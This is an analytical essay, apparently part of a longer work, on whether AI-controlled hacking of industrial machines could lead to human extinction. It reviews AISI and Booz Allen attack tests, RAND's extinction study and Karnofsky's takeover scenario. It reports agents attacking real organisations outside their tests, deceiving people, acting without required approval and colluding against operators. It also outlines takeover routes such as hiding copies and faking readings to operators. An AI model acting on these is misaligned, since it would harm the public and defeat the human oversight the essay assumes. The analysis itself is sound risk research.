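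Suppose attackers and the maker of a controller start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Without AI, each side takes 100 days to find it, and the maker takes another 30 to write a patch. With AI, finding the flaw takes one day and writing the patch takes one more. An office installs the patch a week after its release. A plant installs patches only at a yearly shutdown, so a new patch waits about six months on average. The table shows how long the machine stays unpatched after attackers find the flaw.

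| Who has AI | Office computer | Plant that patches once a year (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 37 days | about 210 days |
| Attackers only | 136 days | about 310 days |
| Both sides | 8 days | about 180 days |
| Defenders only | 0 days | about 100 days |

When both sides get AI, the office's exposure falls by almost four-fifths, but the plant's falls by only about one-seventh. The plant's figure is an average, and the effect varies widely between plants depending on when the next shutdown is. If it is on day 200, AI increases the plant's exposure from 100 days to 199, because attackers learn of the flaw sooner and the shutdown date stays the same. If it is on day 50, AI cuts exposure from 315 days to 49, because the patch is ready for that shutdown and doesn't have to wait for the next one.

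The number of flaws also matters. A search that finds one flaw every 100 days finds three or four in a year. At one a day, it could find hundreds if the code has that many, and all of them would stay open until the shutdown. But if the controller has only ten flaws, AI finds them all in ten days, and a single shutdown will usually close them. At the old pace, the search would have taken almost three years, with at least one known flaw open for most of that time. Attackers also gained first and defenders later in the ten-flaw model, but yearly patching makes the attackers' period much longer.

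The example understates the difficulty of defence in one respect. Attackers can compare a patched program with the old version to see what changed, and may learn of a flaw they would otherwise have missed. Plants that have to wait for a shutdown to install the patch are then running code with a flaw that the maker has in effect made public.

Some devices will never get a patch, because the supplier has closed or stopped supporting them. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes the latest annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found many old systems in the energy sector that were not designed to be connected to the internet. A security executive told ITPro that older operational equipment may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. After AI tests in December 2026, the NCSC advised organisations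 to patch within hours rather than days. It also advised them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Many offices can follow this advice, but a refinery that installed new code within hours would have to skip much of the field testing that NIST recommends.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. One of its measures is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. A typical task is to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length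 was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

These estimates are rough. Experts timed a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the length of the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The cap makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do with more tokens.

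A real intrusion requires many such tasks in sequence, so AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to get through. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version later finished in six of ten attempts.

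If the 32 steps were independent, finishing three times in ten would require a success rate of about 96 per cent at each step, and six times in ten about 98 per cent, so a small improvement at each step would double the chance of completing the attack. However, this network had no defenders, the attacker already had access to it, and ten attempts is a small sample.

A harder range, Zero Energy, produced clearer results. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. The designers did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control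 of the research computers by recovering an administrator's scrambled password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of this cybersecurity simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that pays someone to monitor its network overnight probably spends more than $168 a night. These figures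 don't cover the full cost of an attack, since an attacker also has to get into the network and obtain a model that will carry out the attack.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Critical is the highest category in OpenAI's risk framework. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets, given only a general goal. At the model's launch, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, given the right tools and access, and that the company had strengthened its protections against misuse.

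This is a company's judgement of its own product, but it has some outside support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, describes tests that Irregular carried out with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of a set of 226 challenges built from real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed at more than 60 per cent of them, so even a model in the Critical category can't break into everything. Neither of OpenAI's conditions requires a model to damage a machine.

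### Tests on industrial controls

A model that can take over an office network may still be unable to make a turbine fail. AISI has one range for industrial equipment, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

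Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence contractor, tested AI models on real equipment in a Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of devices, including controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's attack objectives. The testers told the models the boundaries of the network but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance about industrial equipment. In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the zone that controls machinery in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found, took control of and moved the robotic arm, although the rules required models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

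Two details bear on the premise that one intrusion can reach many machines. One model found that a single gateway, a computer that passes commands between operators and equipment, had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. It recognised that it could send real commands through the gateway while showing the operators false readings. Another model noticed that a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, was trying once a second to contact a partner device and getting no reply, and it worked out how to impersonate that partner.

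The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols, much as a skilled engineer might. This limits what patches can do, because a controller that executes any correctly formed command has no faulty code to repair. Changing a default password, however, doesn't require a shutdown or a supplier that is still in business. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor, but the models often found another way. Booz Allen sells security services and chose both the equipment and the objectives, so the eight-out-of-eight result doesn't predict how often such attacks would succeed in working factories.

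Another company, Frenos, tested whether AI models could plan attacks but did not have them carry the plans out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one managed 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos said its tests did not show that AI could choose targets or attack them without human direction. The Booz Allen tests went further by carrying attacks out, but in a laboratory where Booz Allen had already chosen the target.

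### What the simulations omit

AISI's ranges have generally lacked human defenders, and the earlier ones also didn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection but had no security staff or AI to respond to intrusions. Their absence matters a great deal for an attack that takes 15 or 43 hours, because competent staff might notice it in that time, but it would matter less for one that reached the controls in 16 minutes.

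Zero Energy was also easier than its designers intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, so they didn't have to break into its outer computers first. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now use. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results also don't show that a model could hide from a good security team.

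The tests may also have understated what attackers can do, because AISI did not measure how a model would perform with a skilled person steering it, or with a larger budget and better software tools. Many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. The tests don't prove what would happen in a real attack, but they are good evidence that attackers' lack of technical skill will protect poorly defended office networks less and less. They are weaker evidence about well-staffed office networks, and weaker still about plants whose controls have no outside connection.

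### AI agents in real systems

In 2026 some AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. These disclosures concerned computer systems, not physical machinery.

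AISI had a similar incident while comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against "real people and organisations", according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute said it knew of no real-world harm. According to DataCentreNews UK, the institute explained that an agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective in ways the operators hadn't intended, including by deceiving people. Staff contained the incident within about an hour, then worked with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what the agent had left there and warn the affected users.

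The agents were not rogue AIs in the sense used here, because people could still stop them. But their operators had not authorised these attacks, and the agents were skilled and persistent enough to move from a test into other people's systems once they had an opening. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is not a rate for ordinary use, because the testers had asked the agents to attack something and several actions may have come from the same run. Anyone who connected such an agent to a power station would rely on the permissions and barriers around it, and the barriers failed in these cases.

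People are also using AI in their own attacks. The NCSC has reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that combine AI models with ordinary hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In November a cyberattack disrupted online services, but not payments, at the UK ministry that pays pensions and benefits. The prime minister said that AI appeared to have enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. Other attacks hit American waterworks and a British power plant earlier in the year, but as of October nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI, according to Help Net Security.

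### The advantages of defenders

The owner of a program can give an AI model its source code, while an outside attacker often has only the finished program. AISI tried this on its own systems. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed, including errors in access controls, and AISI has fixed them. The best models combined several flaws to reach data they shouldn't have seen. Reading the source code produced the most serious warnings but also the most false alarms, so engineers who knew the system had to check the warnings. Defenders gain less of an advantage from having the source code of open-source software, since anyone can read it, and an attacker might steal the code of other programs.

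Defenders can often use a new model first. The developer can test it privately, let software companies use it to find flaws in their own products, and release it to the public only after those flaws are fixed. It can also train the public version to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse. This head start lasts until attackers obtain an equally capable model. The NCSC estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, and expects open models with Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. According to AISI, the gap was six to ten months in 2025. A thief who copied a leading model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities, could end the head start at once. A rogue AI might not face this delay, because it could be the newest model.

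AI can also repair software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws in widely used free software. The systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. These are encouraging results from models that are now more than a year old, but they cover only repairs to code, not how many devices later received them.

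Some of the defender's advantages have little to do with flaws. Lohn notes that defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and can prepare to recover from damage. An attack takes time, and an intruder may have to get through several defences unnoticed. Defenders also outnumber attackers. AI might strengthen several of these advantages, for example by reading far more network records than any human team could. But Lohn also notes that defenders have to keep their systems working while they protect them, and that they have more bureaucracy than attackers.

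The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a meeting of about fifty specialists, where much of the discussion was about bureaucracy. They broadly agreed that attackers had so far adopted AI gradually, because stolen passwords, deceptive emails and known flaws already worked well. Defenders had useful AI tools but were slow to adopt them. Analysts already faced more alerts than they could handle, regulated companies had to be able to explain what a tool had done, and fitting new tools into old systems cost money. Companies also had too little reason to spend more on security, since they pay the full cost and much of the benefit goes to others.

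One participant expected that AI would let defenders fix software flaws at a speed and scale attackers couldn't match, but thought people would remain much easier to exploit than well-patched software. For example, an attacker could call an engineer at a power station, convincingly imitate a manager's voice, and ask the engineer to load a new program, which no software patch would prevent. Participants also worried that the leading AI companies protected their models' weights poorly, and that governments had too few people who could assess what the models could do.

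The meeting took place in July 2025, when the participants thought AI agents could complete hour-long software tasks about half the time. Their finding that AI had not yet changed the balance therefore reflects an outdated view of what models can do, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 makes it less reliable as an account of what attackers do. Their account of the obstacles inside organisations is less dated. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, funded the meeting and held it with the Federation of American Scientists, but the findings about attackers were more cautious than the institute's involvement might suggest.

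### Dubber and Lazar's case against autonomous cyberweapons

Dubber and Lazar think a state is likely to build the dangerous system on purpose. They call it a Military AI Cyber Agent, a fully autonomous program that plans and carries out cyberattacks. A state would give it a general instruction, such as to disrupt another country's election. One component would research the target, others would find flaws, write code and deceive staff, and a central component would direct them. When they wrote in 2025, separate AI tools could already do most of this work, but no reliable system could choose and carry out the final act by itself. AISI's later results on whole simulated attacks suggest that gap has narrowed.

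Their argument that such agents would threaten infrastructure begins with states' motives. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it, so a military agent would probably be built to attack those supplies. A smaller state that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Fear that rivals will deploy agents first then pushes states to deploy their own without testing them properly.

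Dubber and Lazar argue that if a state lost control of its agent, the agent would be much harder to stop than a robot or a drone. A physical weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself. The copies might spread parts of the model across many countries and replace any that defenders removed, so defenders could not be sure they had removed the agent until they had found every part. An agent that escaped and kept attacking would be a rogue AI, even though people had designed it as a weapon.

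One objection is that autonomous systems break down when they meet something unexpected. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are easier to interpret than streets or battlefields, because messages follow published rules. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 could not adapt at all, yet they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Another objection is that defenders would notice large files being copied. Dubber and Lazar list several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without anyone noticing in time. They also doubt that a treaty would help, because inspectors can hardly verify a ban on software, and a state that proved its honesty by revealing the software flaws it had kept secret would make those flaws useless.

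I find the account of states' motives more convincing than the account of survival. A leading model needs large numbers of specialised chips, and splitting it across distant computers makes it slow and unreliable. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge this but regard it as an engineering problem that a well-funded state might solve within a few years. They cite no agent that has done it, and they say there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous one. The worms did the same thing to every computer, but an agent trying to damage machinery would need to learn how each site works. It could perhaps do so, as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory began to, but it would have to repeat the work at thousands of sites while people tried to remove it.

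Dubber and Lazar claim that such agents could cause a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. By their definition, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is near the lower end of what counts as a catastrophe. A persistent attack on power and water in several countries could reach that level. They recommend keeping such agents away from proxies and criminals, developing AI that can detect and disable them, and maintaining manual controls that still work when the computers can't be trusted.

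### Office software and industrial equipment over time

In the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders against organisations that are slow to patch their office systems. A company that updates automatically and has people watching its network may already be better off, because its suppliers can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. Small companies, hospitals and local governments often have neither the staff nor the money to protect themselves this way. The reported attacks are consistent with this, since attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster.

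In the long run, defenders of office software seem better placed. Developers can find and fix flaws in a program before they release it, so attackers never get to use them. If both sides have AI, as the programmer Vitalik Buterin expects, defenders' access to the source code and their head start should matter more as patches reach computers within hours. Defenders could still lose this advantage if AI leads companies to produce careless code faster than anyone can check it, or if attackers turn to deceiving employees.

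Industrial equipment is in a worse position for now. Suppose that defenders get a new model five months before attackers have one as good, and that suppliers write every patch on the first day. If plants shut down once a year at evenly spread dates, only about two-fifths will have installed the patches when the attackers catch up. An office that patches weekly would have had more than twenty chances to install them. Plants can reduce the danger without patches by disconnecting their controls, changing default passwords and keeping staff who can run the process by hand, though many waterworks evidently haven't done so.

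The long run may be decades away for these machines, because a controller installed this year could still be running in the 2040s. Better search will mostly help when owners replace old equipment with designs that AI has already examined and that can check who is sending a command. Until then, the fourth premise is plausible for poorly protected equipment that outsiders can reach, including some that many people depend on. It is much weaker for plants with isolated controls and alert staff, and it is false for a machine that accepts new code only when someone turns a key, unless an attacker can persuade that person to do so.

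## From seized machines to human extinction

Suppose the first four premises hold, and an attacker gains control of a great many pumps, vehicles, factory controllers and robots before anyone can stop it. The fifth premise is that this control, alone or combined with other means, could lead to the death of every human. Hacking tests can't settle this, because they measure whether an attacker gets into a machine, not how many people die afterwards or who survives.

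### Why killing everyone is much harder than killing many

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote the Scientific American article, thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To prevent that, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in every two million. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a few thousand people scattered over several continents in groups of twenty might never find one another.

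People who live far from cities, grow their own food and rarely meet strangers are more likely than most to survive almost any disaster. They also tend to own the fewest machines that an attacker could seize. More than 600 million people have no electricity at home, and simple equipment such as a hand pump can't be hacked. Many people in remote places would still suffer if supplies of medicine, fertiliser and fuel stopped, and some would die. But seized machines can do the most harm where people and machines are concentrated, and extinction also requires killing people in places with few of either.

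People also respond to danger. They ration food, leave unsafe places, keep strangers away and repair what they can, as the workers in Braham did when they restarted the town's water by hand. People can also cut the power to a machine or wait for it to run down. Most mobile robots work for hours rather than days before they need charging, so an attacker who blacked out a region would soon strand its own robots there.

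None of this makes extinction impossible. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out, partly because some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe humans out if they happened now. An asteroid that darkened the sky would affect even people living in isolation. Seized machines could reach everyone only if an attacker used them to change something that everyone shares, such as the climate, or to help spread something that people pass to one another.

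### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined whether threats of this kind could cause human extinction. A scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician wrote it. Vermeer admits in Scientific American that the team began as sceptics, and that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

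The team took three dangers that people often call existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls these exercises simulations, but Vermeer describes them as analysis. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would have proved much less, because an AI might use a fourth means the team hadn't considered.

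The team first considered nuclear war, which an AI might bring about in three ways: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The war would be cataclysmic, but the team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, mainly because the weapons could not kill everyone. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads. According to Vermeer, these could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

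Dr Geist, a panellist quoted by The Debrief, agrees about today's weapons. Gwern thinks a state could build far larger bombs, but these don't support the argument from existing machines, because an AI would have to manufacture them, which would take time and be visible.

The team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Vermeer goes further in his article, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle in both accounts is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. By then most of its human maintainers would be dead, and the infrastructure it relies on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable.

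The third case, geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave people nowhere to live. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The team called geoengineering with these gases a true extinction threat, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

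Production on this scale looks very hard to conceal. In 2018, scientists who sample the atmosphere detected secret production of a banned ozone-depleting gas, at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. A few hundred million tonnes is tens of thousands of times as much. An AI might falsify some instrument readings, but several countries take their own samples, and thousands of people would have to run the factories without asking what the product was for.

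From the three cases the team derived four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thinks it plausible that developers will create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development and prefers measures that would reduce the danger from any source, such as having fewer nuclear weapons.

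The first four premises of the argument from reprogrammable machines bear mainly on the second requirement. Seized machines could also help a little with deception, for example if a hacked controller showed its operators false readings. But seizing machines doesn't give an AI the objective, and being able to break into them doesn't mean they could keep it running without people.

The hardest assumption to defend in this analysis is that each danger acts alone. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several. If three independent disasters each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive, about 8,000 out of eight billion would survive. Real disasters would leave more survivors, because people who escaped the first by living somewhere remote would have a good chance of escaping the second the same way. The team also noted that a small, impoverished population would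 be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Extinction might then come long after the attack, even if enough people had survived it to revive the species.

### Taking control first and killing later

Critics who work on existential risk replied that the RAND team had used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power by force seldom kill all their subjects. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless. The critics' example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by their figure killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands surrendered after that raid, which had killed about 0.01 per cent of its nine million people.

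The critics argue that once an AI ruled in this way, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would not need a single attack that reached every island. It could hire people, mislead them about the purpose of their work, or order some to kill others, as past regimes have done in genocides. The critics also doubt that people could list in advance the methods available to an AI much cleverer than they are.

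This reply matters for the fifth premise because, if an AI takes control first, seized machines don't need to kill many people. They only need to help the AI win, perhaps by threatening a city's water or stopping an army's vehicles. The many people whom hacked machines can't reach are also less of an obstacle, because an AI with centuries to spare could build other machines to reach them.

But Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Germany had an army on Dutch soil as well as bombers overhead. The Dutch commanders also surrendered because they believed it would save lives, and people who expected to die either way would have much less reason to give up. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and Allied armies ended the German occupation within five years. An AI would have to make nearly two hundred countries submit and leave nobody outside its control who could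 rescue them.

To have unlimited time, an AI would also need secure control. Suppose that people living under an AI had a 1 per cent chance each year of overthrowing it. The AI would have a 37 per cent chance of still being in power after a century, and less than a 1 per cent chance after five centuries. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. These constant rates are only illustrative, because an AI might reduce the danger as it consolidated its rule, for example by disarming everyone. But the critics' argument still depends on a loss of control that is close to permanent from an early date.

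An AI in control would still need a reason to kill everyone. It might want the land and materials, or see people as a lasting threat, but it might also leave them alone or keep them as workers. The reply therefore shows that RAND's conclusion covers only some of the ways humanity might die out, not that a takeover would usually lead to extinction.

### An AI's dependence on human workers

An AI runs on physical equipment that people look after. Workers mine and deliver fuel, operate power stations, mend transmission lines and keep data centres' cooling systems running. Chips also fail. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Software restarted the training after nearly all of them, but it can't physically replace a broken part. Making replacements is harder still, because only one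 company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

An AI that killed these workers before it could replace them might therefore destroy itself. Sceptics such as the journalist Timothy B. Lee stress this dependence on people. Lee has argued that an AI's power would depend on how much of the physical world it controlled, however intelligent it was, and that people can decide how much control to give it.

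According to an argument published in 2023, an AI could kill everyone and survive only if it first had robotic infrastructure, meaning machines that supply its power, repairs and new chips without human help. To be safe for the AI, this infrastructure would have to stay hidden until the attack, take little time to build and need no people. Microscopic robots that copied themselves might meet these conditions, but nobody has built any, and many people doubt that anyone could. Ordinary robots are more plausible, but a country that noticed a hostile AI building robot factories could bomb them before they were finished.

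According to the same argument, an AI might also manage without any miraculous technology. It would secretly rule one country through human leaders, spend about a year making robots that build more robots, and only then attack the rest of the world. The main difficulty would be the chip factories. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet reverses this order by starting a nuclear war while it has hardly any robots, which destroys much of the industry it would need to make them.

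Others have replied that an AI could begin with far less. It might survive the collapse of civilisation with some captured robots, a room of computers and a roof covered in solar panels, then build more robots from parts salvaged from abandoned cars and factories. Solar panels usually last 25 to 30 years. There are also simpler ways to make chips. Companies avoid them because they are slow and expensive, but an AI with no competitors might not mind.

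This plan could fail because the original robots would deteriorate as they worked, and a robot assembled from scrap would probably be less precise than the one that assembled it. A thousand robots from an undamaged factory would have a much better chance than one, since they could repair one another. The plan also depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to control a robot skilfully. If each robot needed only a few advanced chips, the computers left behind in one city might be enough for a large workforce, but if each needed thousands, the salvaged chips would soon run out. Nobody knows how many chips a robot would need, so an AI that could wait for better robots would have a strong reason to do so.

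An AI might not have to wait in hiding, either. People are already automating warehouses, mines and factories because it is profitable, and they would gladly sell an AI company a data centre maintained by robots. In time, machines might do all the work that an AI depends on, without any AI having seized anything. This would also make people more dependent on the machines, because fewer people would still know how to do the work.

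So AI's dependence on human workers is a strong protection in 2026, but it will weaken as robots improve. It doesn't protect against an AI that conceals its aims until robots can replace those workers.

### Karnofsky's case that AI could take over industry

Holden Karnofsky gives the best-known argument that dependence and the off switch would not save us. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he asks who would win if AI systems turned against humanity, leaving aside why they would. He assumes AIs that can do what a skilled person can do from a computer, rather than superintelligent ones, and their advantage is their numbers.

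His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The calculations used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had enough computing power for the training could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each one.

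Both inputs are guesses about a system that he assumes will arrive around 2036. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computing power, there would be three million copies. That would still be a formidable workforce, about as large as the staff of a very large army, but far smaller than the population of a continent.

Karnofsky answers the objection that people could unplug the servers by arguing that the AIs would first obtain property safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises and have them rent buildings and computers. Or they might take over their own developer's servers and make everything look normal to the staff. The AIs could use this headquarters to design weapons, build factories and break into equipment elsewhere. They might also work with unsuspecting manufacturers on robots with hidden backdoors. Once the headquarters had enough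 destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack some small countries.

He thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If people ran only a few human-level systems, large amounts of computing power would be available for rent, and a single escaped AI could use it to copy itself. He also doubts that early warnings would be enough, because revolutions often move quickly from scattered trouble to open fighting once people see a chance of winning together.

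Much of the argument depends on Karnofsky's assumption that AIs around the world, including the ones people rely on for defence, would join the same side. If many stayed loyal to their users, the hostile AIs would face an opponent with similar numbers and far more property. In some incidents, AI agents have worked together against their operators' wishes, which makes the assumption more plausible than it once was. But cooperation between agents within a single test is far more limited than cooperation between every company's AIs in a war.

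His claim is also broader than extinction. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all, and people would survive the last two. His scenario is strongest as an account of how AIs might stop depending on human goodwill. They would buy into, infiltrate and redirect existing industry while its human workers kept it running, rather than secretly build their own from nothing. This answers the claim that an AI would have to choose between a visible building programme and suicide. But the process would take time, and for most of it the AIs would be the more dependent side.

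### Attackers who don't mind dying

Several of these objections assume that the attacker wants to live. An AI might have a goal it could complete before its computers stopped, or it might not care what happened to it after the attack. A few human attackers have also been willing to die. The prospect of a dead power grid or of retaliation would not deter such attackers.

The other objections remain. Survivors would be just as scattered, as able to isolate themselves and as hard to find. An attacker that doesn't care about surviving humanity's extinction still has to last until the extinction is complete. If its machines stop when a tenth of humanity is left, or a thousandth, it has failed. RAND's fourth requirement, the ability to operate without human maintainers, therefore applies to a suicidal AI as well as to one that plans to rule.

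Geoengineering is a partial exception, because the gases would stay in the air long after the AI had stopped working, so the AI might not need to outlast its victims. The Sociable lists the minimum abilities as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction, and does not mention surviving alone. But the AI would have to do all the manufacturing while people were still alive, monitoring the atmosphere and able to close the factories. Not needing to survive would not help it with this stage, which is the harder part of the plan.

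A suicidal AI may also be less likely to get that far. An AI that wants to survive has reasons to gather resources, hide copies of itself and wait. One that didn't care about surviving would have reason to do these things only insofar as they served its goal, and might attack early with whatever it could reach. The most dangerous AI would be one that was patient enough to prepare for years and didn't care what happened after its attack.

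### Three roles for seized machines

Seized machines could contribute to extinction by killing people directly, by disabling the response to some other threat, or by keeping an AI running after the people who maintained it had died.

Of the ways seized machines could contribute to human extinction, direct killing, the one shown in films, matters least. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on two Californian ports that puts about a million people at risk, or one in 8,000 of the world's population. Most of them would presumably live, and Vermeer and colleagues never claim that hijacked robots alone could kill everyone. Larger numbers of more capable robots would kill more people, but they would still be concentrated in rich cities, need charging, and face people who had learnt that the robots were dangerous.

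In the second role, the machines make another disaster worse. A country in a pandemic needs electricity for its hospitals, clean water, deliveries of food and medicine, and communications that people trust. Suppose, for illustration, that a disease would kill 2 per cent of the world's people if these services worked and 20 per cent if they didn't. An attacker who used the machines to disable these services everywhere would add more than 1.4 billion deaths, far more than any direct use of the machines would cause, but 6.4 billion people would still be alive.

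The effect on extinction is smaller because the people most likely to be the last survivors depend least on hospitals and deliveries. But even a self-sufficient island may need news from outside, because a remote community can isolate itself only if it learns of the danger in time. Disabling communications could deprive some communities of that chance, although the sudden silence would itself be a warning. In terms of the single-domain argument, seizing the grid would not be sufficient for extinction, but it might weaken people's defences in another domain.

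Machines in the third role, which could run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, would remove an AI's main reason for keeping people alive. They would also give it time to look for survivors. That time was missing from RAND's pandemic case, and the critics' scenario of slow extinction assumes it. Machines in the first two roles, such as a seized pump or car, can do harm for a day without making an AI any less dependent on people.

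### Placing the routes by who intends the killing

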